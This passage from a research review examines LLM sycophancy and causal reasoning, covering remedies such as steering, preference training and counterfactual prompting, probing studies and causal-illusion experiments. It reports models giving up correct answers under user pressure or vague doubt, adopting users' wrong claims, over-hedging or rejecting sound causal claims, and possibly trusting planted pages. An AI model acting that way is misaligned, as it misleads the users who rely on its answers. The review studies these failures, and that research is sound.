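The gentle instruction almost eliminated the effect of wishes but lowered the model's score by 21 points on questions where no user had expressed a view. Neither instruction helped much when users said they had reasoned their way to an answer but gave no argument. In Qwen, the gentle instruction lowered the first figure only from 51.3% to 48.3%. As the correlations showed, when these instructions made models resist users more, the models also tended to update less on credible sources.

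An instruction that covers both sides can do better. He et al. told models to distinguish information in the context from unsupported claims by the user. When a user and a passage contradicted the model's first answer in different ways, five open models followed the passage 35% of the time on average without the instruction and 51% with it. All five also became less ready to follow the user relative to the passage. The instruction therefore preserved warranted updating, at least if every passage counts as reliable.

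### Training on both pressure and evidence

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned models on pairs of responses, one of them preferable to the other. One set of pairs taught the model to keep a right answer under pressure, and another taught it to correct a wrong answer when it received evidence. A third version of the training used both. The results for Llama 3.1 8B varied greatly between four kinds of question. Each cell gives the change in how often the model gave in to pressure, followed by the change in how often it updated on a reference note, in percentage points:

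| Questions | Trained to resist | Trained to update | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6, +0.1 | +20.7, +7.8 | −20.8, +11.9 |
| Little-known people and things | −41.9, +9.6 | −26.4, +11.5 | −46.9, +13.5 |
| Checking factual claims | −32.9, −53.7 | +4.2, −12.5 | −26.4, +0.9 |
| Arithmetic word problems | −25.9, −18.3 | +11.7, +15.0 | +11.1, +7.3 |

In fact-checking, training the model only to resist pressure made it much less likely to update when it should, and this drop was larger than the drop in how often it yielded when it shouldn't. On little-known subjects, the same training improved both behaviours, so the trade-off is common but not inevitable. Training on examples of both resisting and updating improved both behaviours on three of the four sets. This worked less well on Qwen3 8B, which rarely gave in to pressure before the training and gave in more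 often on three of the four sets afterwards.

### Steering hidden states and attention

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's hidden state, as in Modell's experiment on release years. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, it lowered the effect of users' stated beliefs and doubts only slightly, from 57.4% to 55.0% in Llama and from 51.3% to 50.3% in Qwen.

The difficulty may arise partly because the directions for yielding and updating are similar. Ma and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between them was typically about 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. They therefore subtracted from each vector its component along the other. After this change, 10 of 36 settings improved updating without increasing yielding, up from 5. In the best setting for Llama 3.1 8B, yielding fell by 9.4 points and updating on a reference note rose by 4.5. Since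 these results come from the best of many settings on a single dataset, the true gains are probably smaller.

He and colleagues had more success by steering attention. Their method first asks the model to quote the parts of the prompt that contain pressure from the user and the parts that contain relevant information. When the model answers, the method reduces its attention to the first group and increases its attention to the second. If a group of tokens receives a share s of the attention and the method multiplies its weight by λ, the new share is

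λs / (1 + (λ − 1)s)

For example, if the user's claim receives 20% of the attention and λ is 0.3, its share falls to 7%. The method uses the model itself to identify which words apply pressure, so it needs no labels or correct answers.

In Qwen3.5-9B, steering lowered the rate at which the model followed a user's wrong claim from 24.5% to 6.0% and raised the rate at which it followed contradicting passages from 50.5% to 60.2%. Applying the same changes to randomly chosen words made both figures worse than in the original model, so the improvement depends on which words are changed. Removing all attention to the user's claim lowered the rate of following wrong claims further, to 1.9%, but also lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 92.9% when the user was right. A milder reduction in attention avoided this loss.

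The model still updated in this case because the method deliberately strengthened updating. This strengthening could also make the model more vulnerable to a planted page, which it would probably quote as relevant information. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test sources of uncertain reliability.

### Asking what the answer would be if the user had said the opposite

Counterfactual prompting deals with the way a user frames a question. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measure the effect of framing by adding opposite remarks to the same question, such as "It is certainly the case" and "It is certainly not the case". Their score is

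S = log₁₀ [P(yes, given a nudge towards yes) / P(yes, given a nudge towards no)]

If a model answers yes to 60% of questions after the first remark and 30% after the second, S is log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. A score of zero means the remarks make no difference, and a negative score means the model tends to contradict them.

Their remedy has the model answer in five steps. It identifies what the user is suggesting, considers the answer under the opposite suggestion, reasons from general knowledge, decides what it would say if it ignored the user, and then gives a final answer. On debate questions where the user sounded certain, this lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02. Telling models not to be sycophantic was less reliable, and it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic.

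The comparison does not show that considering the opposite suggestion helped, because the remedy also gave the models room to reason and ten worked examples, while without it they had to answer in a single token. Bhalla and Gligorić did not compare the remedy with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The remedy also pushed Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict users, to a score of −0.37 when users sounded certain. At that score, a model says yes less than half as often when the user suggests yes as when the user suggests no.

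With the remedy in place, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to explicit evidence for or against a claim while largely ignoring how the user had framed it. The other five models were not checked for this, so whether they did the same is unknown.

### Rewarding resistance and responsiveness separately

Reinforcement learning can reward the two behaviours separately. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pairs each question with two opposing passages and has an authority figure endorse the answer that the first passage supports. The model could give the right response to the first passage just by deferring to the authority, but with the second it had to follow the evidence against the authority.

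The reward had separate terms for staying close to the answer the model gave without pressure, following the passage, taking the side the opposing passage supported, avoiding vague agreement and, on factual questions, being correct. The unpressured answer changed with the passage, so a model could not earn a full reward by repeating one answer regardless of the evidence.

In five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this training reduced the adoption of wrong answers suggested by users by about 16 percentage points on a separate test. Llama 3.1 8B's rate, for example, fell from 71.5% to 55.0%. The training also increased responsiveness to evidence. On factual questions, the average probability that the model's answers to two opposing passages contradicted each other, as they should, rose from 0.30 to 0.42. When the researchers left out the term for taking the opposing passage's side,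 the probability was only 0.24, so resistance to pressure alone did not produce responsiveness.

The evidence on updating is weaker than the evidence on resistance. The same automatic judge of agreement and contradiction produced both the training reward and the responsiveness scores, so the models may partly have learned to score well with that judge. Llama's reported score for contradicting answers after preliminary fine-tuning also needs explaining, because it is −0.78 and an average probability cannot be negative. On another test of sycophancy, Mohsin and colleagues found that the training reduced excessive validation of users but did not reduce acceptance of a user's framing or moral position.

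In this training, the passages were always more reliable than the authority. A model could therefore learn to favor documents over people, which would be a mistake when a knowledgeable user is correcting a planted page. Teaching it to weigh the two would require examples in which the document is unreliable and the user is right.

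## Causal knowledge that the context keeps out of the answer

A model that answers a causal question wrongly may lack the knowledge it needs, or it may have that knowledge and fail to use it. More training on causal problems could help in the first case, and a better prompt might be enough in the second, but a test score doesn't show which case applies.

Hidden states can contain information that never reaches the output. For example, a probe read time horizons from Pythia 12B far better than the model could label them. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the model's last layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the cases the model got wrong. The task had about 50 possible answers and no causal content.

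### Probed and stated answers

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) looked for such a gap in causal questions. They took 80 questions whose stated facts contradict common sense (for example, that smoking prevents lung cancer) from CLadder, the generator of formal causal questions. Nine open models had to answer yes or no immediately. In the same forward pass, they applied a linear probe to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They had fitted the probe only to questions that agree with common sense.

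| Model | Probe correct | Stated answer correct | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 96.9% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 99.4% | 47.5% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 98.8% | 46.3% | 87.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.4% | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.4% | 52.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 99.4% | 48.7% | 18.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.1% | 48.7% | 95.0% |
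| DeepSeek 7B | 97.5% | 47.5% | 100% |

The last column comes from a separate check, in which a few of the accuracies differ slightly. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the answer the evidence supports but revert to common sense when they reply. Two results rule out some simple objections to this conclusion. Probes fitted to random labels scored only 64% to 69% on average, and the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same gap, so assistant training did not create it.

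The claim about common sense fits the scores less well. The right answer to these questions contradicts common sense, so a model that always followed common sense would score close to zero. Most of the models scored near 50%. Two of them answered yes to every question and scored 47.5%, the share of questions for which yes was correct.

The probe also had a different task from the model. Ding and Zhang scored it on how well it told questions apart from versions with cause and effect swapped, using 160 records in total. They acknowledge that it could have done this partly from the form of the question. They therefore rely more on a stricter test with six kinds of item, 24 of each, which separates direct causes from common causes, mere correlations and misleading uses of the word "cause". In Qwen 2.5 14B and Mistral 7B, the probe and the models' stated answers were both right on every item.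 The best-controlled test is thus good evidence that the hidden states contain causal direction, but it shows no gap between the hidden states and the answers.

Even the probe's success depends on how the questions are worded. When Ding and Zhang fitted a probe to one phrasing of the questions and tried it on four others, it averaged 67.2%, and on some phrasings it did no better than chance.

### Erasing, swapping and patching

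Ding and Zhang then changed the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 7B to test whether the model uses the information the probe decodes. They made all three changes at layer 27, which they describe as the model's last.

For the erasure test, they took 30 pairs of questions, each pair differing only in which event was the cause. They measured how far the model's next-word probabilities differed within a pair, then removed the direction along which the hidden states of such pairs differ most. This reduced the difference in probabilities by 96.3%. Removing a direction derived in the same way from nonsense questions reduced it by 31.7%, and removing a random direction had almost no effect. The output therefore depends on this direction. But removing the main difference between two hidden states should make the outputs more alike whatever that difference represents, and the measure does not take into account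 which answer is right.

The single-direction test replaced a question's position along that direction with the average position for commonsense questions. Accuracy on the 80 questions went from 50.0% to 51.2%, and pushing the position further gave 48.7%. Changes along random directions had about the same effect. With so few questions, the test could have missed an effect of up to about ten points. The first change was also small, because the two kinds of question differed in average position by only about half a standard deviation.

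Whole-state patching seems to give the strongest result. Ding and Zhang took the 42 questions the model had answered wrong and replaced the entire hidden state at the last token with one from a commonsense question it had answered correctly. The model then got 24 of the 42 right, compared with 13 when the replacement came from another question chosen at random.

However, this is not evidence that the model knew the 24 answers. The model computes its next word from exactly the state that the researchers replaced, so the patch makes it give the other question's answer, which is correct whenever the two questions have the same right answer. To show that the original state contained the knowledge, an intervention would have to extract the right answer from that state without importing an answer from elsewhere.

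Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy depended heavily on the form of the question. It was right 26.3% of the time when asked whether one event caused the other, and 98.8% of the time when choosing between two arrows, one in each direction. The correct arrow was always option A, but a preference for A probably doesn't explain the result, since the model chose A only 37.5% of the time when A stood for "yes" and B for "no". The two questions may not be equivalent. If smoking prevents cancer, the arrow still runs from smoking to cancer, as common sense suggests, but "no" is a natural answer to whether smoking causes cancer.

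Written reasoning also reduced the errors. On another yes-or-no version, where the right answer was always yes, worked examples with reasoning raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy from 11.3% to 78.7%. Ding and Zhang attribute the gain to a general rule that the examples taught. They found the gap in immediate answers from models that are now old. Frontier models that reason first have scored above 93% on CLadder as a whole, though that score has problems too.

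### Worlds where correlation points the wrong way

It is hard to know what causal knowledge a large model has, because nobody can search all of its training data. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial worlds. In the test worlds, a hidden confounder made the correlation between X and Y negative even though X raises Y.

A drug that doctors give in larger doses to sicker patients shows how this can happen. Let Z be the severity of the illness, 1 for severe and −1 for mild, with both equally common. X is the dose compared with the average, Y is a recovery score, and nobody records Z. The rules of this small world are:

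X = Z + 0.5 or Z − 0.5, equally often

Y = 0.5X − 2Z

Each extra unit of the drug raises recovery by 0.5. But these are the patients a hospital would see:

| Severity (unrecorded) | Dose X | Recovery Y |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 1.5 | −1.25 |
| Severe | 0.5 | −1.75 |
| Mild | −0.5 | 1.75 |
| Mild | −1.5 | 1.25 |

The correlation between dose and recovery is −0.81, and the best-fit line through the four points falls by 1.1 for each unit of the drug. But within each level of severity, the larger dose goes with better recovery. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

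An experiment sets the dose independently of severity. Under do(X = 1), severe patients score 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 and mild ones 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, an average of 0.5. Under do(X = −1), the scores are −2.5 and 1.5, an average of −0.5. Recovery therefore rises with the dose, although in the hospital's records it falls. One of Xun's worlds was similar, with a correlation of −0.86 and an effect of +0.53.

Xun's models had 25.7 million parameters. Each read a few records from a world, which came from observation, from interventions on X or from both, and then predicted Y for five values of do(X). Xun fitted a line to the predictions and checked whether it sloped the right way. Three models went through the same training except for the kind of record in their contexts:

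| Records in the context | Right direction | Nearly flat | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Both kinds | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The four errors in the last row are about what chance would produce. In the drug example, a researcher with one experimental patient at each dose would see recovery fall as the dose rose in one case out of four, when the high dose went to a severe patient and the low dose to a mild one. Even after Xun averaged the predictions over eight sets of records, a perfect reader of the data would get the direction wrong about 9% of the time.

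The model in the second row had experimental evidence in its context, but its predictions often contradicted it. To test whether the model could use that evidence, Xun removed the observational records at test time, without retraining. The model was then right in 7 of 9 worlds, and the average slope of its predictions rose from −0.09 to 0.56 of the true slope. Doubling the number of interventional records while keeping the observational ones did not help.

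The suppression grew with the number of observational records. Of 37 worlds, the model got 31 right with one such record in the context, 22 with two and 17 with four. The records' contents also mattered. In a test on 33 worlds, the model got 16 right with genuine observational records, 21 with records from a different world, and 25 with all the records' numbers replaced by zeros. Any plausible observational data therefore lowered accuracy, and data from the same world appeared to lower it most.

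Following the correlations was reasonable in training, where most pairs of variables had no strong confounder and the correlation usually gave the right direction. The mistake was letting correlations outweigh experiments that contradicted them.

### How far the small models carry

Xun concludes that the ability is in the weights and that the context stops the model from using it. This is less certain because raising X always raised Y in both the original training worlds and the 50 test worlds. A model that had learned only to predict an increase would have got all 50 right.

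Xun tested the models on 50 worlds built from CLadder, in 27 of which X lowered Y. The interventional model still predicted an increase in 24 of those 27, and the mixed model, trained on both observational and interventional records, did so in 25. Xun then retrained both models on worlds where X could raise or lower Y. On worlds like those in its training, the interventional model's slopes reached 0.74 of the true ones, so it had learned to infer the direction of an effect from experiments. The mixed model's slopes stayed near zero. The ability that returned when Xun erased the observational records may therefore have been partly a habit of predicting increases.

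A larger version with 0.93 billion parameters gave a weaker result. It still got the direction wrong more often with mixed records (14 of 44 worlds) than with only interventional ones (3 of 50). But it got the direction right in only 14 of those 50 worlds, and most of its predictions were nearly flat.

The experiment is best read as showing that such suppression can happen in a transformer. It doesn't show how often this happens in a commercial assistant, which has been trained on textbooks about confounding and can write code to analyse the data, whereas Xun's models had a vocabulary of 41 symbols and no knowledge beyond numbers. But DeepSeek V4-Pro, a large model, made a similar mistake when it gave the observed rate as its answer to the question about charging batteries slowly. That error fits Xun's account, but nobody has tested whether removing the observational figures would have prevented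 it.

### Asking a model to think again

The competing influence can also be a person. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, tested five commercial models on short cases, each with a causal claim to accept or reject. A model can fail by agreeing too easily or by refusing to accept any causal claim, and an overall score doesn't distinguish between these failures.

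In the simplest cases, all five models rejected at least 96% of the unsound claims. They differed much more on the sound ones, of which Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted only 40%. It rejected some because other conditions were also necessary, which is true of almost any cause. For example, it denied that striking a match had caused it to light, because oxygen and the chemicals in the match head were also needed.

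Chang tested models on 304 cases about interventions, using two kinds of pressure. In the first, the user called the faulty conclusion obvious and said that colleagues agreed. This had almost no effect on most of the models. In the second, the user responded to every answer, right or wrong, by saying it might be inaccurate and asking the model to think again. The first column of figures below comes from the simplest cases, and the other columns come from the second kind of pressure.

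| Model | Sound claims accepted | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 87.8% | 12.7% | 64.9% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 98.0% | 37.9% | 33.3% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 96.7% | 75.2% | 100% | 27.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 81.6% | 75.8% | 5.4% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 61.8% | 20.7% | 100% | 87.2% |

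Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first answers were right 96.7% of the time, or odds of 29 to 1, so a vague doubt is far too weak a reason to change them. Only GPT-3.5 became more accurate when challenged, mainly because it had more errors to correct. Of the other models, GPT-5.2 was the most selective about which answers it changed, but it still lost slightly more right answers than it gained.

Chang's most striking claim is that GPT-5.2 correctly rejected 20% of invalid counterfactuals while the older GPT-4 Turbo rejected 75%, apparently because GPT-5.2 replied "conditional" in 92% of cases. Chang calls this paralysis, but the evidence for that is doubtful. In Chang's example of the failure, a man presses a button and a machine beeps, and GPT-5.2 answers that whether it would have beeped anyway depends on what else could trigger it. Yet the test's own answer key lists "conditional" for a nearly identical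 case about a button and a light. Elsewhere the paper attributes only 15% of GPT-5.2's answers to excessive hedging and counts 59.5% as correct, which is hard to reconcile with a model that hedged 92% of the time and was usually wrong to do so.

The proposed remedy, Recursive Causal Audit, is based on a pattern Chang noticed in pilot tests, where a model would identify a confounder in its written reasoning and then call the claim valid in its final verdict. A second model acts as a judge without knowing the right answer. It checks that the reply has all the required parts, that the reasoning doesn't contradict itself, that the verdict follows from the reasoning, and that the first model has not just adopted the user's view. If the reply fails, the first model tries again with the judge's criticism and an instruction to be sceptical and ignore the user's hints. After repeated failures, it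 must meet stricter demands, such as listing the variables and stating what further evidence would change the verdict.

Chang reports that under this procedure GPT-5.2 hedged less on counterfactuals and the models accepted more sound claims and rejected more unsound ones. Chang shows these improvements in a chart without exact figures and did not test which part of the procedure produced them. Consistent but wrong reasoning would pass the audit. An instruction to ignore every hint could also make a model reject a user's valid correction, as some general remedies for sycophancy do.

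### Requests for advice

Users often want help with a plan without asking whether the evidence for it is sound. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, compared this situation with one where the user does ask, using six scenarios about companies adopting AI. In the academic version, the prompt gave a finding, such as a 40% fall in the time consultants took to write reports, and asked the model to examine it from a causal perspective. In the advisory version, a manager wanted help with a decision or a proposal. A reply counted as cautious if it named a specific problem with the causal claim, such as a confounder or reverse causation.

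Depending on the model, 92% to 100% of the academic replies were cautious, but only 7% to 18% of the advisory ones were. Okumura suggests that the models can express caution but that trying to be helpful suppresses it.

The prompts in the appendix support a simpler explanation for much of the drop. The main text describes the statistical content of the two versions as identical, but five of the six advisory prompts contain no statistics. The academic prompt on job cuts, for example, reports a correlation of 0.61 between investment in AI and reductions in staff. The advisory prompt only asks how to argue at a management meeting that AI should be used to cut jobs. The model has no correlation in front of it to be cautious about. Separating the one advisory prompt that kept its figure from the other five changes the picture:

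| Model | Academic | Advice, figure included | Advice, no figure | Advice, after a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 40% | 0% | 73.3% |

When the scenario included the figure, three of the four models gave cautious replies every time. That column is based on ten replies per model to a single scenario, in which the manager asked a more open question about how to judge whether to adopt AI. The other managers had mostly made up their minds, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the missing figures from the effect of pressure to support a plan.

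The last column comes from a repeat of the advisory test in which Okumura followed each reply with a request to reconsider it "from the perspective of causal relationships". The follow-up named no particular problem, but most replies now raised one, so the models could apply the idea to these plans once someone mentioned causation. Whether they should have done so unprompted depends on what the user asked. A good adviser would probably question a plan to cut jobs based on AI's supposed benefits, but a manager who asks where to start with AI agents has not made a causal claim.

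### Causal illusions in headlines and ratings

In the earliest of these behavioural studies, *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) asked three models to write a news headline for each of 100 research abstracts from a website of absurd correlations. Three of the researchers sorted the headlines by hand. GPT-4o mini wrote causal headlines for 35% of the abstracts and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 34%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, close to the 22% that an earlier study had found in press releases written by people. When the user wrongly described the finding as causal, all three models wrote more causal headlines, and GPT-4o mini's rate rose the most, by 17%.

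One of the headlines, "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power", asserts a cause, but it is also a joke, and a model could write it for the same reason a newspaper would. The researchers did not ask the models whether the abstracts showed causation.

In a follow-up, *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked the same three models to rate a treatment's effectiveness directly, from 0 (ineffective) to 100 (totally effective). Each of 1,000 prompts listed 20 to 100 patients, some of whom had taken the treatment. The recovery rate was the same with and without it, so the records gave no sign that the treatment worked. GPT-4o mini's average rating was 76, and it never answered 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 33.

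Zero is too strict a standard for some of these prompts. One group used established drugs, such as paracetamol for fever, and data from a few dozen patients should not persuade anyone that paracetamol does nothing. The instructions were also confusing, because they asked for a number from 1 to 100 and then defined 0. But neither problem explains an average of 76, and the models rated invented medicines at least as highly as real ones. The models had to find and compare the recovery rates in a long list, apparently without being prompted to reason first, so they may have miscounted before making any causal judgment.

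Newer models still infer causal links between events when the connection is ambiguous. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026), nine models, including GPT-5.2, and 100 people read two scenarios in which a causal connection was plausible but uncertain. The models tended to rate the events as more connected than people did. The paper treats the midpoint of the scale, labelled "uncertain", as the correct answer. That is debatable when a connection is plausible, so the comparison with people is more informative than how far the models' ratings are from the midpoint.

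Another of their tests shows how easily a reasonable choice can look like an illusion. It describes one company with 16 positive and 8 negative reports and another with 8 and 4, and asks which to invest in. Both have the same share of positive reports, so Mai and colleagues expect an unbiased investor to choose each half the time. But someone who starts out with no idea of a company's quality should estimate the chance that its next report is positive as

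(positive reports + 1) / (all reports + 2)

This gives 17/26, or 65.4%, for the first company and 9/14, or 64.3%, for the second. The first is slightly better, so an investor who must pick one should pick it every time.

### What a recovered answer says about knowledge

Okumura's reminder and Xun's erasure both produced better answers without adding any facts about the case, so the weights and the remaining context must have been enough for those answers. This rules out the explanation that Okumura's models had never learned about confounding.

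This does not show that the models had already formed the objection when they wrote their first replies. The reminder starts a new computation, which may be the first to involve confounders. Similarly, someone who can multiply 17 by 24 on request was not withholding the answer, 408, beforehand. Okumura therefore makes a claim only about what the models express, not about their internal representations, although the word "suppression" suggests otherwise.

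The changes of answer in Chang's experiment are harder to interpret. There were only two possible verdicts, so a model that reverses almost all its answers will also correct its errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected every wrong answer, but this is weak evidence of causal knowledge because it also abandoned three quarters of its right answers. Cases where the written reasoning names a confounder but the verdict doesn't account for it are stronger evidence, because the knowledge appears in the model's own text. Even then, the written reasoning may have had little effect on the verdict. Chang acknowledges that the findings are behavioural and don't show what in training caused them.

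The headlines are the weakest evidence of what a model knows, because each abstract came with only one kind of request. If a model wrote a causal headline and was then asked in a fresh conversation whether the abstract showed causation, a correct "no" would show that it had known better, while a wrong answer would suggest that it may not have known.

Mai and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many features, to find which features changed in an open model when they reminded it not to infer unsupported links. Adding those changes to the hidden states as the model wrote its answer weakened its tendency to connect ambiguous events. But the changes came from the reminder, so adding them may have acted as a second reminder rather than letting the model express a judgment it had already made.

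To find such a judgment, researchers would need an open model that shows Okumura's effect when both prompts contain the same figures. They could train a probe on the academic prompts to detect whether a confounder is present, then apply it to the advisory prompts before the model starts its answer. If the probe also worked on those prompts, strengthening the signal it detects should make the advice more cautious only when a confounder is present.
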